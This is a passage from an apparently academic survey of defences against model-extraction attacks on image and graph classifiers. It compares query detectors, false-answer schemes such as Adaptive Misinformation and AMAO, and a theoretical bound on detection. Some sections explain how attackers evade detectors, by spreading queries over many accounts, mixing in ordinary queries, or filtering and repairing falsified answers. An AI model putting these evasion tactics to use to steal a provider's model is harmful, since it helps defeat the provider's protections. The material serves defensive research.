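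SAME did best against every attack, but it flagged 44% of honest queries, which makes it unusable at that setting. Its lead over outlier exposure may also be smaller in practice. Zhang and colleagues measured 94.8% for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 with similar pictures as outliers, and Wang and Xiao measured 87.2% for plain confidence without outlier training, both higher than SAME's 84.0%. Knockoff Nets can select its queries, so these numbers are not strictly comparable. But the victim with outlier exposure was only 80.8% accurate in Xie and colleagues' tests, while Atli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 victim was 94.6% accurate. A weaker classifier is probably less sure about honest pictures, which would make a confidence-based detector look worse than it would with a more accurate victim.

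EDM requires the most computation of the three, because the company has to train several networks and run all of them on every query. Training took 2,015 seconds, compared with 1,563 for outlier exposure and 170 for SAME. The 170 seconds appear to cover only the victim and not SAME's autoencoder, which needed 500 passes through the training data. The victim's accuracy was 80.4% under EDM and 83.3% under SAME. SAME needs no outliers for training, but each query has to go through the autoencoder and the auxiliary classifier as well as the victim.

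### Detectors that use a client's query history

PRADA, by Juuti and colleagues, uses only the distances between one client's queries. For each new query, it finds the nearest earlier query that the victim put in the same class and records the distance. Among natural images, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. JBDA moves pixels by a fixed step, so many of its queries lie at nearly the same distance from an earlier one, which creates spikes in the distribution. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for normally distributed data. It raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold.

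PRADA detected JBDA quickly. On handwritten digits it took 120 queries, of which the first 100 were genuine images. On traffic signs it took 430, just as the attacker ran out of genuine images. JBDA-TR was harder to detect on traffic signs, because its large steps happened to produce distances between queries like those between natural images. PRADA missed it at thresholds of 0.87 and 0.90. A threshold of 0.94 detected it after 440 queries, but also raised many false alarms on sequences of photographs taken while approaching the same sign, as a self-driving car might send.

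PRADA mostly fails against the other attacks. Knockoff Nets takes all its queries from a collection of natural images, so the histogram of distances between them has no spikes. *D-ADD* shows that the histograms for CIFAR-100 queries look much like those for honest queries, even when 10% to 30% of the attacker's queries are genuine CIFAR-10 images. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that PRADA flagged none of 300,000 generated digits and was too slow for a commercial service. *Dagger* (2026), an attack on graph classifiers, apparently raised no alarm either. PRADA could still complement a confidence threshold, since it detects some altered images that the victim answers with high confidence.

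Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, combine a history with feature distance. The service stores the features of each account's latest $N$ queries and groups them by predicted class. For class $c$, it compares the mean $\mu_c^a$ and covariance $\Sigma_c^a$ of the account's features with the values $\mu_c^r$ and $\Sigma_c^r$ from the training data:

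$$d_c = \|\mu_c^r-\mu_c^a\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big[\Sigma_c^r+\Sigma_c^a-2(\Sigma_c^r\Sigma_c^a)^{1/2}\big]$$

The first part is the difference in averages, and the second is the difference in spread. The account's score, called ADD, is the average of $d_c$ weighted by the number of queries in each class. Classes the customer never sends do not count, so a shop that photographs only shoes is not penalised for sending no shirts.

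With eight queries per account, ADD separated CIFAR-100 queries perfectly from honest CIFAR-10 ones. Detection by confidence had an AUROC of 89.1%, and PRADA had 41.8%, which is worse than guessing. Attacks on a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 pictures were harder to detect, and ADD's AUROC was 97.9% even with 256 queries per account. ADD needs no training, adds less than 5 milliseconds per query, and stores about 64 kilobytes per account for 64 queries with 256 features each.

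Much of ADD's lead may come from using several queries at once, whereas Mei and colleagues scored confidence one query at a time. If scores are roughly normal and independent, averaging $N$ of them changes the AUROC from $\Phi(s)$ to $\Phi(s\sqrt N)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 89.1% ($s = 1.23$) would then rise to 99.98% with eight queries ($s\sqrt N = 3.5$). The real gain would be smaller, because an honest customer's queries resemble each other and their scores are not independent. Still, a company should try averaging confidence over each account's queries before building anything more elaborate.

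An attacker can partly evade any detector that relies on account history by opening new accounts, and ADD is particularly vulnerable to this. *D-ADD*, a longer version of the same work, fills each new account's history with features from the training data. This protects new customers from false alarms, but it also makes an attacker's first queries from every new account look more benign.

*FDINET* (Yao, Li et al., 2023) measures distance to individual images instead of class averages. These images, called anchors, are 20 or 100 training images per class that the victim classifies with high confidence. The method computes a query's distance to each anchor of its predicted class in five layers of the network, and a small classifier uses these distances to classify the query as an attack or not. A client's score is the share of 50 or 500 queries classified as attacks. In batches of 50 sent to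 a CIFAR-10 classifier, FDINet detected 80% of Knockoff Nets batches and 90% of JBDA batches, with 4.1% false positives, and all batches from a data-free attack, with 1.7% false positives. To use it, the company needs access to the inner layers, a set of outliers for training, and a way to tell clients apart.

### How many flags are correct

A detector's usefulness, like the choice of threshold, depends on how rare attack queries are. Suppose a service receives a million queries, 1% of them from attackers, and uses model confidence to detect attacks. At the rates measured for CIFAR-10, it would flag 33% of the attack queries and 5% of the legitimate ones.

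- Of the 10,000 attack queries, the detector flags 3,300.
- Of the 990,000 honest queries, it flags 49,500.

Only 3,300 of 52,800 flags are correct, or about 6%. For every attack query that the company refuses or falsifies, it does the same to 15 honest ones. In general, with a share $\pi$ of attack queries, a detection rate $d$ and a false-positive rate $f$, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

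For CIFAR-10, the separate classifier has a detection rate of 96% and a false-positive rate of 4%, so about 20% of its flags would be correct. For retina images, the rates are 99% and 1%, so exactly half would be correct. With a detection rate of 33%, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.33% to reach half, and a threshold that strict would also catch fewer attack queries.

The AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on the mix of traffic. When Xie and colleagues reduced the share of attacks among queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier from 50% to 1%, SAME's AUROC fell only from 89.4% to 86.9%. Its AUPR, which is the share of flagged queries that are attacks, averaged over all detection rates, fell from 94.2% to 50.9%.

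### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses attack data from a source that was not used to train the detector. For three of the four victim models in Yao and colleagues' tests, FDINet's training outliers and the simulated attacker's images came from different parts of the same collection. Those results apply to a company that has guessed where the attacker will get images. For the fourth victim, a face classifier, the two sets came from different collections, and FDINet still detected 84% of Knockoff Nets batches of 50.

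In *Model-Guardian*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on images from one data-free attack and two other image generators, then tested it on seven data-free attacks. When the detector worked on the images themselves, it caught 97% of queries from the attack it was trained on but only 57% to 79% from the other six. They then converted each image into gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel affects the output of another pre-trained network. This raised detection to 98% for the familiar attack and 91% to 97% for the others. A test with only the familiar attack would have shown almost no difference between the two versions.

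The unseen data used to test a detector should also include other types of attack. Yang and colleagues' detector looks for traces left by image generators, and its training examples of honest queries included ImageNet photographs, so it would probably let through the photographs that the Knockoff Nets attack sends.

The honest queries need as much variety as the attacks. FDINet succeeded on faces even though the attack images were also faces, because it had learned to tell the victim's collection of faces from other collections. A real customer's photographs would also come from another collection, so the detector might flag them too. Mei and colleagues tested this kind of shift for other classifiers by taking honest queries from a second collection with the same classes. They count honest queries as "positive", so their "false-positive rate" is the share of attack queries that the detector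 misses, the reverse of Xie and colleagues' usage. The table converts their results to detection rates at the threshold that flags 5% of honest queries.

| Victim and honest queries | Confidence: AUROC | Confidence: detection | ADD: detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, its own test images | 89.1% | 65.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, photographs from STL-10 | 77.4% | 42.2% | 98.9% |
| Digits, their own test images | 98.7% | 94.7% | 100% |
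| Digits, from US postal data | 81.9% | 43.2% | 92.0% |

The detection rate of the confidence method fell by more than half on digits, though the new images still showed the digits 0 to 9. ADD's rate fell much less. *D-ADD* corrects for the shift by adding a step that moves each query's features towards the averages of its likely classes, but this does not always help. With the same 16 queries per account, the step raised the detection rate on the postal digits from 92.0% to 98.0% but lowered it on the STL-10 photographs from 98.9% to 94.3%.

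Comparisons also need thresholds tuned to the same false-positive rate, and the same number of queries for each detector. In Yao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with batches of 500, PRADA caught every JBDA batch and FDINet caught 91%, but PRADA flagged 36% of honest batches and FDINet none. These figures don't show which detector would catch more at the same false-positive rate. Both Yao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues report that PRADA detected nothing in batches of 50. The original PRADA makes no decision until it has more than 100 distances, so the zeros may reflect only the batch size. Yang and colleagues' results for batches of 500 are better evidence against PRADA, which caught 13% to 32% of the attack batches while flagging 34% of the honest ones.

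The simplest fair way to compare detectors is to set all their thresholds on the same honest queries, at the same false-positive rate, and then measure the false-positive and detection rates on new data. Some of the new honest queries should come from a later period. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) did this with chat traffic, and thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks of honest traffic.

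## What to send back to a flagged query

The company can respond to a flagged query by refusing to answer, returning only the top label, making the customer's computer do some work before it gets an answer, or returning a false answer. A detector that flags 5% of honest queries may be acceptable if the customers who sent them only wait a few seconds longer, but not if they unknowingly receive wrong answers. The company therefore has to choose its response and its detection threshold together.

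### What each response costs an honest customer

A customer whose query is refused gets no answer, but knows that the query was refused and can send a clearer photograph or ask a person. A refusal also shows an attacker which queries the detector caught. The attacker can discard those, train on the true answers to the rest, and gradually learn what kinds of picture get through.

If the service answers flagged queries with only the top label, a wrongly flagged customer still gets the label but not the probabilities. This would be a problem for a clinic that uses the probabilities to decide which cases to pass to a doctor, although the clinic could infer from their absence that confidence was low. An attacker also gets the label, and labels alone are often enough to train a fairly good clone.

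Proof of work delays the answer without changing it. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, the server sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer has to find a suffix so that the hash (a scrambled digest of fixed length) of the string plus suffix starts with at least $k$ zero bits. It can only do this by trial and error, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average, while the server can check the solution with a single hash. Twenty zeros take about a million attempts, and each further zero doubles the work. About one puzzle in twenty takes more than three times the average time.

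In the published version, the difficulty of a user's puzzles depends on how revealing their queries are, not on the model's confidence. The company trains several networks on its own data and gives a query a higher score if they disagree about it. The puzzles get harder as a user's total score rises, so the service has to tell users apart. Attackers' totals rose up to seven times as fast as honest users'. The puzzles multiplied attackers' computing effort by up to 100 and honest users' by less than two.

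A company could instead require a computational puzzle only for low-confidence queries. If each puzzle takes 10 seconds and the detector catches 33,000 of an attacker's 100,000 queries, the attacker needs about 92 hours of extra computing, or just under an hour on 100 rented machines. A wrongly flagged customer waits only 10 seconds, but the penalty is also mild for an attacker who can afford to rent the machines.

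A false answer is the most harmful response for an honest customer, who may act on it. Atli and colleagues discuss a related scheme that plants occasional false answers so that the owner can later recognise a clone. They warn that this would be unacceptable in some deployments, and conclude that accurate detection has to come first. The advantage of false answers is that they damage the attacker's training data, whereas the other responses only withhold information or slow the attacker down.

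### Adaptive Misinformation

Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence answers a query in three steps.

1. The victim, trained with outlier exposure, computes its probabilities $f(x)$ and its confidence $c$.
2. A second network, the misinformation model $\hat f$, computes false probabilities for the same input. It learns from the company's own labelled images, but its training loss is $-\log(1-\hat f_y(x))$, where $\hat f_y(x)$ is the probability it gives the correct class. The loss is almost zero when that probability is almost zero, and 2.3 when it is 0.9, so the network learns to be wrong.
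3. The service returns a blend of the two:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(c-\tau)}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the share of misinformation in the answer, $\tau$ is the confidence threshold, and $\nu$ sets how abruptly the service changes from true to false answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi used $\nu = 1000$ throughout. They say the total computation is less than twice that of the victim model alone.

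The paper does not discuss what happens when the threshold is close to 1. The values in the table below were calculated from the paper's formula, not taken from its experiments.

| Confidence | Misinformation at a threshold of 0.9 | Misinformation at a threshold of 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 99.995% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.91 | 0.005% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 99.99% |
| 0.999 | 0% | 50% |
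| 1 | 0% | 27% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the blend changes almost all at once, with the weight on the misinformation falling from 99% to 1% between confidences of 0.895 and 0.905. At 0.999, the threshold is so close to the maximum confidence that the weight can't fall to zero, and even a query with a confidence of 1 gets 27% misinformation. An honest customer would still see the right label, but the reported confidence could drop from 1 to 0.73.

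An overconfident victim needs a threshold this high. In the earlier ten-class example, a confidence threshold of 0.9996 separated the honest query from the unrelated one. With $\nu = 1000$, the honest query would get 41% misinformation and the unrelated one 93%. The company can fix this by raising $\nu$. At a threshold of 0.999, raising it from 1,000 to 5,000 cuts the lowest possible misinformation weight from 27% to 0.7%. The company can also compute the weight from a score whose values are less crowded together, such as confidence at a temperature of 4, where the original $\nu$ works as intended. A third option is to return either the true answer or the misinformation, without blending them, which would avoid the problem altogether.

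### Results against Prediction Poisoning and Deceptive Perturbation

Kariyappa and Qureshi compared their defence with two that alter every answer, whether or not the query looks suspicious. The first is from Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020), in *Prediction Poisoning*, who had concluded that passive measures such as truncating the output do not stop these attacks. Prediction Poisoning also returns a blend,

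$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\eta$$

but here the company fixes $\alpha$ in advance. It chooses the false distribution $\eta$ so that a clone training on the answer adjusts its weights in a direction as far as possible from the one the true answer would give. Orekondy and colleagues report that this multiplied the attacker's error rate by up to 85 with little effect on honest users.

In the comparison, the attacker sent 50,000 Knockoff Nets queries and used the victim's own network architecture for the clone. The best-known result is for Flowers-17, a dataset of 17 kinds of flower. When the defences lowered the victim's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%, the clone reached 14.3% under Adaptive Misinformation and 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning. Guessing would give 5.9%, so the first clone was close to worthless, but few companies would give up seven percentage points of accuracy for this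 protection. Kariyappa and Qureshi's summary reports a more practical result, a drop in clone accuracy of up to 40% for a loss of less than 0.5% in the victim's.

At its strongest settings, Prediction Poisoning reduced the victim's accuracy to zero, yet clones of the digit and flower classifiers were still about 50% accurate. The false answers still contained much of the true ones. For example, the victim's true probabilities for the beagle photograph are 0.936 for beagle, 0.047 for collie and 0.017 for pug. Mixing 40% of this answer with 60% of a false one that gives pug a probability of 1 produces 0.374, 0.019 and 0.607. The top label is now pug, but beagle is still 20 times as probable as collie, and a clone can learn from that. Adaptive Misinformation removes almost all of this information by replacing nearly the whole answer to a flagged query.

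The second rival, Deceptive Perturbation, keeps the top label and distorts the probabilities. It lowers high probabilities and raises low ones in such a way that two different true values can give the same returned value, which makes the distortion hard to undo. In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, a clone trained on 19,200 answers from a CIFAR-10 classifier agreed with its victim on 40% of test images, down from 82% without the defence. The victim's accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%. But honest users lost most of the information in the probabilities. On handwritten digits, each class probability moved by 0.17 on average, close to the maximum of 0.2 for ten classes.

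An attacker can avoid the distortion by ignoring the probabilities. Clones trained on the labels alone reached 78% agreement, so the defence only increased the number of queries needed, to four times that of an attacker with true probabilities. Kariyappa and Qureshi likewise found that Deceptive Perturbation was only slightly better than no defence. Against their own defence, Knockoff Nets attackers who used only labels did worse than those who used the full answers, because many of the labels were false.

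Adaptive Misinformation had a smaller advantage against JBDA, where it was only comparable to Prediction Poisoning or slightly better. A likely reason is that JBDA's altered images are harder to detect. JBDA's clones were less accurate to begin with, and at some settings the attacker did better with labels alone.

### Why it helps to falsify only some answers

A defence that alters every answer equally can't preserve honest customers' labels without also giving attackers correct ones. When the victim model assigns nearly all its probability to one label, blending in less than about 50% false content leaves that label on top for everyone, and blending in more can change it.

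Detection lets the company target false answers at the attacker. If it catches 90% of the attacker's queries and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, the company can send completely false answers to 90% of the attacker's queries while leaving 95% of honest users' answers unchanged.

Selective falsification has an advantage only to the extent that the attacker's queries are flagged more often than customers' queries. On Atli and colleagues' retina images, confidence flagged 5% of each, so selective falsification would hurt the attacker no more than the customers. Kariyappa and Qureshi also concede in the conference version of their paper that neither approach suits customers who use the confidence values in further processing.

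### AMAO: one false answer in sixteen

AMAO, by Jiang and colleagues, falsifies far fewer answers, and only for users whose suspicion score is too high. It divides such a user's queries into groups of sixteen and falsifies the answer to one query in each group. That query should have the largest gap between its highest and lowest class probabilities, because a false answer there does the most damage to the clone's training. The service swaps those two probabilities or, if it returns only labels, sends the least likely class.

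The service has to answer each query before it sees the next, so it cannot wait to see which gap is largest. Jiang and colleagues treat this as an optimal stopping problem. The best rule for a long series is to let the first $1/e$ of the items pass, about 37%, then take the first one that exceeds all earlier ones. For a group of sixteen, the service gives true answers to roughly the first five queries, then falsifies the next one whose gap is larger than all earlier gaps. If none qualifies, it falsifies the sixteenth. This picks the query with the largest gap about 39% of the time.

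An attacker might notice that two nearly identical pictures get different answers. AMAO therefore stores each query it answers falsely with a perceptual hash, a 64-bit fingerprint that changes little when someone slightly alters an image. If the same user sends a similar picture, the service repeats the false answer. JBDA makes many near-copies of each starting image, so repeating false answers could raise their share well above one in sixteen. The stored answers are also evidence of theft, because clones tend to reproduce them and independently trained models almost never do.

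AMAO's choice of query is bad for a user wrongly marked as malicious. Adaptive Misinformation falsifies low-confidence answers, whereas AMAO replaces confident answers, which are usually right, with the class to which the victim model assigns the lowest probability. Such a user would lose close to the full 6.25% in accuracy. Jiang and colleagues report a utility loss below 3%, but they attribute it to a change in how they train the victim model, so it does not measure this harm.

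AMAO reduced clone accuracy much more than Deceptive Perturbation or Adaptive Misinformation in a comparison that limited every defence to altering one answer in sixteen. Adaptive Misinformation normally falsifies nearly every query it flags. AMAO's victim models also had adversarial training (training on altered images so that small alterations are less likely to change the label), which alone made them harder to clone. The result shows that AMAO uses a few false answers well, but not that it beats Adaptive Misinformation as designed.

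### A defence for graph networks

Some services classify graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds, instead of pictures. Wen, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, presented a selective defence for such services in August 2026. Their system, GraphRP, does not use confidence. It summarises a graph's structure with statistics such as the number of connections per node and the eigenvalues of its Laplacian matrix, which describe its overall shape. It then measures the squared distance $d$ to the nearest of five typical structures in the training data and computes

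$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(d-\tau)}}, \qquad \gamma = 10$$

This weight is close to 0 for familiar structures and close to 1 for strange ones. Overconfidence in the victim model does not affect it, because the score does not use the victim's output.

GraphRP uses the victim model itself to produce the false answer. It leaves the network's original weights unchanged and adds a learned disturbance, multiplied by $\alpha$, to the signals in each layer, a technique called model reprogramming. The disturbance is trained to keep answers correct on the company's own graphs and to make them very different from the original answers on a sample of outliers.

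On MUTAG, a set of molecules that may cause genetic mutations, GraphRP lowered the accuracy of one type of clone from 76.5% to 60.3%, compared with 72.2% under Adaptive Misinformation. The victim's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.2%. On NCI1, a set of over 4,000 compounds, the clone's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 52.1%, but the victim's fell by three points. On COLLAB, a set of social networks, GraphRP's margin over Adaptive Misinformation was only two points. GraphRP added 8% to the running time, while Adaptive Misinformation more than doubled it and Prediction Poisoning multiplied it by eight.

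Wen and colleagues state that GraphRP also beats refusing flagged queries or answering them with low confidence, but the table they cite includes neither. Their test of an attacker who imitates the structure of honest graphs is also hard to interpret. The attacker's clone reaches 61.5% accuracy in the main results but 50% to 57% in the appendix. The appendix figures are below what the ordinary attack achieved, which suggests the imitation was poor.

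### Filtering and repairing false answers

An attacker who knows about the defence may try to discard the false answers. Under Adaptive Misinformation with a threshold of 0.9, every true answer has a top probability of about 0.9 or more, so the attacker could keep only answers at least that confident. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that the attacker would need many more queries, since only a small share get true answers, and that a user who sends so many unrelated queries is easy to block. They add that the company can give true and false answers the same range of confidence by flattening the true ones or sharpening the false ones. Sharpening is better, because flattening changes what honest customers see.

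How well the first reply works depends on the detector. To collect 60,000 true answers, an attacker must send 60,000 divided by the share of queries that escape detection, which is about 90,000 queries if the detector catches 33% and 1.5 million if it catches 96%. The Deceptive Perturbation paper quoted prices of 1 to 10 dollars per thousand queries in 2018, so the larger attack would cost between 1,500 and 15,000 dollars. This may still be less than the cost of labelling a dataset, so blocking suspicious accounts matters more than the price. AMAO's false answers are harder to filter by confidence, because swapping two probabilities leaves the highest value the same.

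Other attackers try to repair the answers. The D-DAE attack trains a network to estimate the true probabilities from the altered ones. Jiang and colleagues found that it somewhat weakened the defences they tested, though AMAO still performed better than the other defences. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) makes a more detailed comparison. The table gives the accuracy of Knockoff Nets clones with and without repair by D-DAE.

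| Victim | No defence | Prediction Poisoning | The same, repaired | Adaptive Misinformation | The same, repaired | Top label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects (Caltech) | 83.0% | 66.2% | 80.2% | 76.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Bird species | 71.3% | 49.9% | 60.9% | 52.1% | 39.1% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 59.4% | 63.1% | 63.5% | 61.9% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 83.5% |

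D-DAE undid much of Prediction Poisoning's effect on three of the victim models. It hardly helped against Adaptive Misinformation, where it made three of the four clones worse. This fits Kariyappa and Qureshi's argument that an answer from a separate network leaves little of the original answer to recover.

Adaptive Misinformation was much weaker here than on Flowers-17, even without repair. It lowered the CIFAR-100 clone's accuracy by only 2.5 points and the four victims' accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points. It probably had trouble detecting the attacker's queries, because Caltech shares many labels with the ImageNet queries, and the CIFAR victims were trained with house numbers as outliers while the attacker sent photographs of objects. Returning only the top label to everyone protected three of the four victims better, without reducing their accuracy.

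Tang and colleagues also tested a stronger form of repair, which estimates each true answer by averaging the candidates that could have produced the altered one. It brought the Caltech clone under Adaptive Misinformation to 82.8%, almost the same as with no defence. This result is best read as a worst case, because the candidates were drawn from near the true answers, which a real attacker does not have.

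The ModelGuard paper proposes a defence, ModelGuard-S, that alters every answer and so needs no detector. It sorts answers with the same top label into groups and returns one representative answer for each group. Because many true answers lead to the same returned answer, no repair method can identify the original. The best clone under any of the paper's attacks reached 75.2% on Caltech and 55.6% on birds, compared with 83.0% and 71.3% without a defence. Honest customers still get the correct label and a rough version of the probabilities. On CIFAR-10 the best clone still reached 85.4%, because with only ten classes the labels are enough to copy the model.

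The same experiments show how two of the responses would work together. Attackers who used only the labels from Adaptive Misinformation had the same information they would get from a service that returned only labels, and false ones to flagged queries. Their clones reached 67.2% on Caltech, 27.3% on birds, 52.8% on CIFAR-100 and 80.3% on CIFAR-10. All four scores were lower than with true labels alone, the bird score by almost half. Averaging the answers to several altered copies of each picture raised the bird clone trained on true labels from 49.1% to 53.3%, and might recover some accuracy here too. The combination suits customers who need only a label and can tolerate an occasional false one.

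## Attackers whose queries look like ordinary ones

A detector can work only to the extent that attack queries differ from honest ones. If an attacker sends a dog-breed classifier the same kinds of dog photographs as its customers do, no score can distinguish their queries, however well the company trains the network or chooses the temperature. A short calculation gives the exact limit.

### The best any detector can do

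Let $P(x)$ be the probability that an honest query is the picture $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that an attack query is. The total variation distance between honest and attack queries is

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |Q(x)-P(x)|$$

It is 0 when attackers and customers send exactly the same mix of pictures, and 1 when they never send the same picture. For every detector, the detection rate $d$ minus the false-positive rate $f$ is at most $V$. To see why, let $A$ be the set of pictures that the detector flags. Then

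$$d-f=\sum_{x\in A}\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big)\;\le\sum_{x:\,Q(x)>P(x)}\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big)=V$$

The inequality holds because the second sum contains every positive difference and no negative ones. The last step holds because $P$ and $Q$ both sum to 1, so the positive and negative differences cancel, and the positive ones make up half of the total absolute difference. The proof holds for any score, so the limit is the same whether the defence chooses $A$ by confidence, feature distance or a separate classifier.

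With a distance of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the detection rate is therefore at most 25%. Suppose the dog-breed service receives three kinds of picture in these proportions:

| Picture | Honest queries | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs of dogs | 70% | 50% |
| Blurred photographs of dogs | 25% | 25% |
| Other animals | 5% | 25% |

If customers and attackers send the same pictures within each row, the distance V is half of 0.2 + 0 + 0.2, which is 0.2. A detector that flags all the other animals catches 25% of attack queries and flags 5% of honest ones, and this difference of 20 percentage points is the largest possible. Flagging the blurred dogs too would raise the two rates to 50% and 30%, leaving the difference unchanged. The bound also limits the AUROC to $1-(1-V)^2/2$, or 68% in this example.

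A company doesn't know $Q$, so it can't compute the distance $V$, but it can find a minimum value for $V$ by testing a detector on sample attacks. The separate classifier that Atli and colleagues put in front of their CIFAR-10 victim caught 96% of attack queries with 4% false positives, so the distance in that test was at least 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. Plain confidence caught only 33% with 5% false positives. The bound allowed a far better result, so the problem was the confidence score. The bound starts to matter when attackers choose more ordinary pictures.

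Similar limits apply to detectors that keep a record of earlier queries. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda et al. derive upper bounds on the detection rate of these detectors, although the attackers they study are looking for adversarial examples rather than copying the model.

### One account or thousands

An attacker can reduce the distance by mixing in honest queries. If a share $a$ of an account's queries are attack queries, the account's traffic follows $aQ+(1-a)P$, and its difference from honest traffic is

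$$aQ+(1-a)P-P = a(Q-P)$$

so the distance shrinks to $aV$. With one attack query in eight, the share from AMAO's example, a distance of 0.92 falls to 0.115. Mixing makes the account look more ordinary, but each unrelated picture is as easy to flag as before. It therefore helps against a defence that judges users, as AMAO does, and not against one that responds to each query separately, as Adaptive Misinformation does.

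A company that judges accounts can compensate by waiting for more queries. Suppose the dog-breed service flags every picture of another animal and marks an account as suspicious once the account has enough flags. The results below assume that queries are independent.

| Queries per account | Flags needed | Honest accounts marked | Attack accounts marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 37% |
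| 20 | 4 | 1.6% | 77% |
| 50 | 7 | 1.2% | 98% |

A very weak detector becomes a good one after 50 queries from the same account. But an attacker who spreads 50,000 queries over 10,000 accounts sends only five from each, so the company misses almost two-thirds of them. Campaigns against chatbots have already used large numbers of accounts.

Mixing also delays detection within a single account. If only one in eight of the attacker's queries is an attack query, the share of flagged queries falls from 25% to 7.5%, compared with 5% for an honest customer. The company then needs about 1,750 queries instead of 50 to tell the attacker from an honest customer about as reliably. Roughly 220 of those are attack queries, so the attacker gets more than four times as many useful answers per account. However, the attacker also has to find over 1,500 ordinary pictures.

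Atli and colleagues consider charging every customer upfront for more than 100,000 queries. This would make it too expensive to spread an attack over many accounts, but it would also exclude customers who can't afford the fee. They expect identity checks and rate limits to slow an attack without preventing it, and to inconvenience honest users as well.

### Honest customers with unusual pictures

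The table is based on the assumption that 5% of each honest customer's queries are of other animals. The average would be the same if one customer in twenty, perhaps an animal shelter, sent only such queries and the rest sent none. The company would mark every such customer as suspicious, even if it waited for more queries.

The bound applies to each customer separately. For a customer whose queries have the distribution $P_i$, the detection rate minus that customer's own false-positive rate is at most the distance between $P_i$ and $Q$. If the shelter and the attacker send the same pictures, the distance is 0, and any rule based on the queries that accepts the shelter also accepts the attacker. An attacker who looks like an ordinary customer therefore poses the same problem as a customer who looks like an attacker. The company can only separate them with information from outside the queries,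 such as a contract or a verified identity.

### Do attackers really lack the right data?

Kariyappa and Qureshi assume that the attacker has limited data, which amounts to assuming that $V$ is large. Atli and colleagues reject this assumption because an attacker who knows what the service is for can find suitable pictures online or buy them. They say that their own classifier's true-negative rate would fall to 50% in the worst case, and they regard this weakness as inherent in every method that looks for out-of-distribution queries. The bound supports them. At a distance of 0, the detection rate can't exceed the false-positive rate, so the detector does no better than flagging queries at random.

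The argument is especially strong when a company trained its classifier on public web images, because an attacker can download images from the same places. Generators such as Stable Diffusion may give the attacker more images, but these would need testing to see whether they match customers' photographs.

Attackers also have a reason to want relevant data even when there is no detector. When Atli and colleagues cloned the CIFAR-10 classifier with random ImageNet photographs, the clone recognised 79% of horses, compared with 96% for the victim. The victim had labelled few of the query pictures "horse", and Atli and colleagues suggest that a realistic attacker would add pictures for such classes. Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot (2022) say more generally that attackers who know more about the data distribution can more easily design queries that extract a lot of information. According to *Beyond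 Labeling Oracles* (2023), research on extraction has not adequately accounted for this prior knowledge. Many attacks with impressive results start with a few unlabelled samples from the victim's own distribution, or with a larger number from a similar one.

Jiang and colleagues designed their defence, AMAO, for attackers with limited data, and acknowledge that it is less effective against someone who holds the complete training set without its labels. Such an attacker could use semi-supervised learning, which trains a network on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Relevant data would then make each query look ordinary and also reduce the number of queries needed, leaving less evidence in each account.

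They suggest comparing queries with the private training images and testing whether a suspected clone learned from those images. Both make sense if someone has leaked the training set. Image matching would not catch an attacker who photographs different dogs, and this attacker seems more likely than one with the company's private files.

The assumption is most plausible where relevant data are scarce. A factory's photographs of faults in its own parts, for example, may exist nowhere else, and an outsider can't easily imitate them without seeing some. But data that seem hard to obtain can be public. The retina images that Atli and colleagues used came from a competition on the public website Kaggle.

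Even where relevant data exist, a detector can make the attack more expensive by forcing the attacker to collect them. Suppose finding and checking each suitable picture costs 10 cents. An attacker who needs 60,000 pictures would pay $6,000 for them, compared with $60 to $600 for the queries at the 2018 prices of $1 to $10 per thousand. The added expense would deter some people who would otherwise send free ImageNet photographs, but it would matter little to a competitor in the same business, who may already have the pictures.

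Both sides are therefore right about some services, and a company can test which kind it runs. It could give an employee a week and a small budget to collect pictures as an attacker would, without access to internal data, and then run the detector on them. If the detector flags these pictures at hardly a higher rate than honest queries, the assumption has failed for that service.

### What cryptography says about watching queries

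The total variation bound covers detectors with unlimited computing power. A real detector has to be fast, so it may miss a difference that takes too long to find. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) shows that a learner can exploit this. Its motivating example is a biologist who has to run laboratory experiments in full view of everyone but wants to be the only person to learn anything from the results. An extraction attacker is in a similar position, since the company sees every query and answer.

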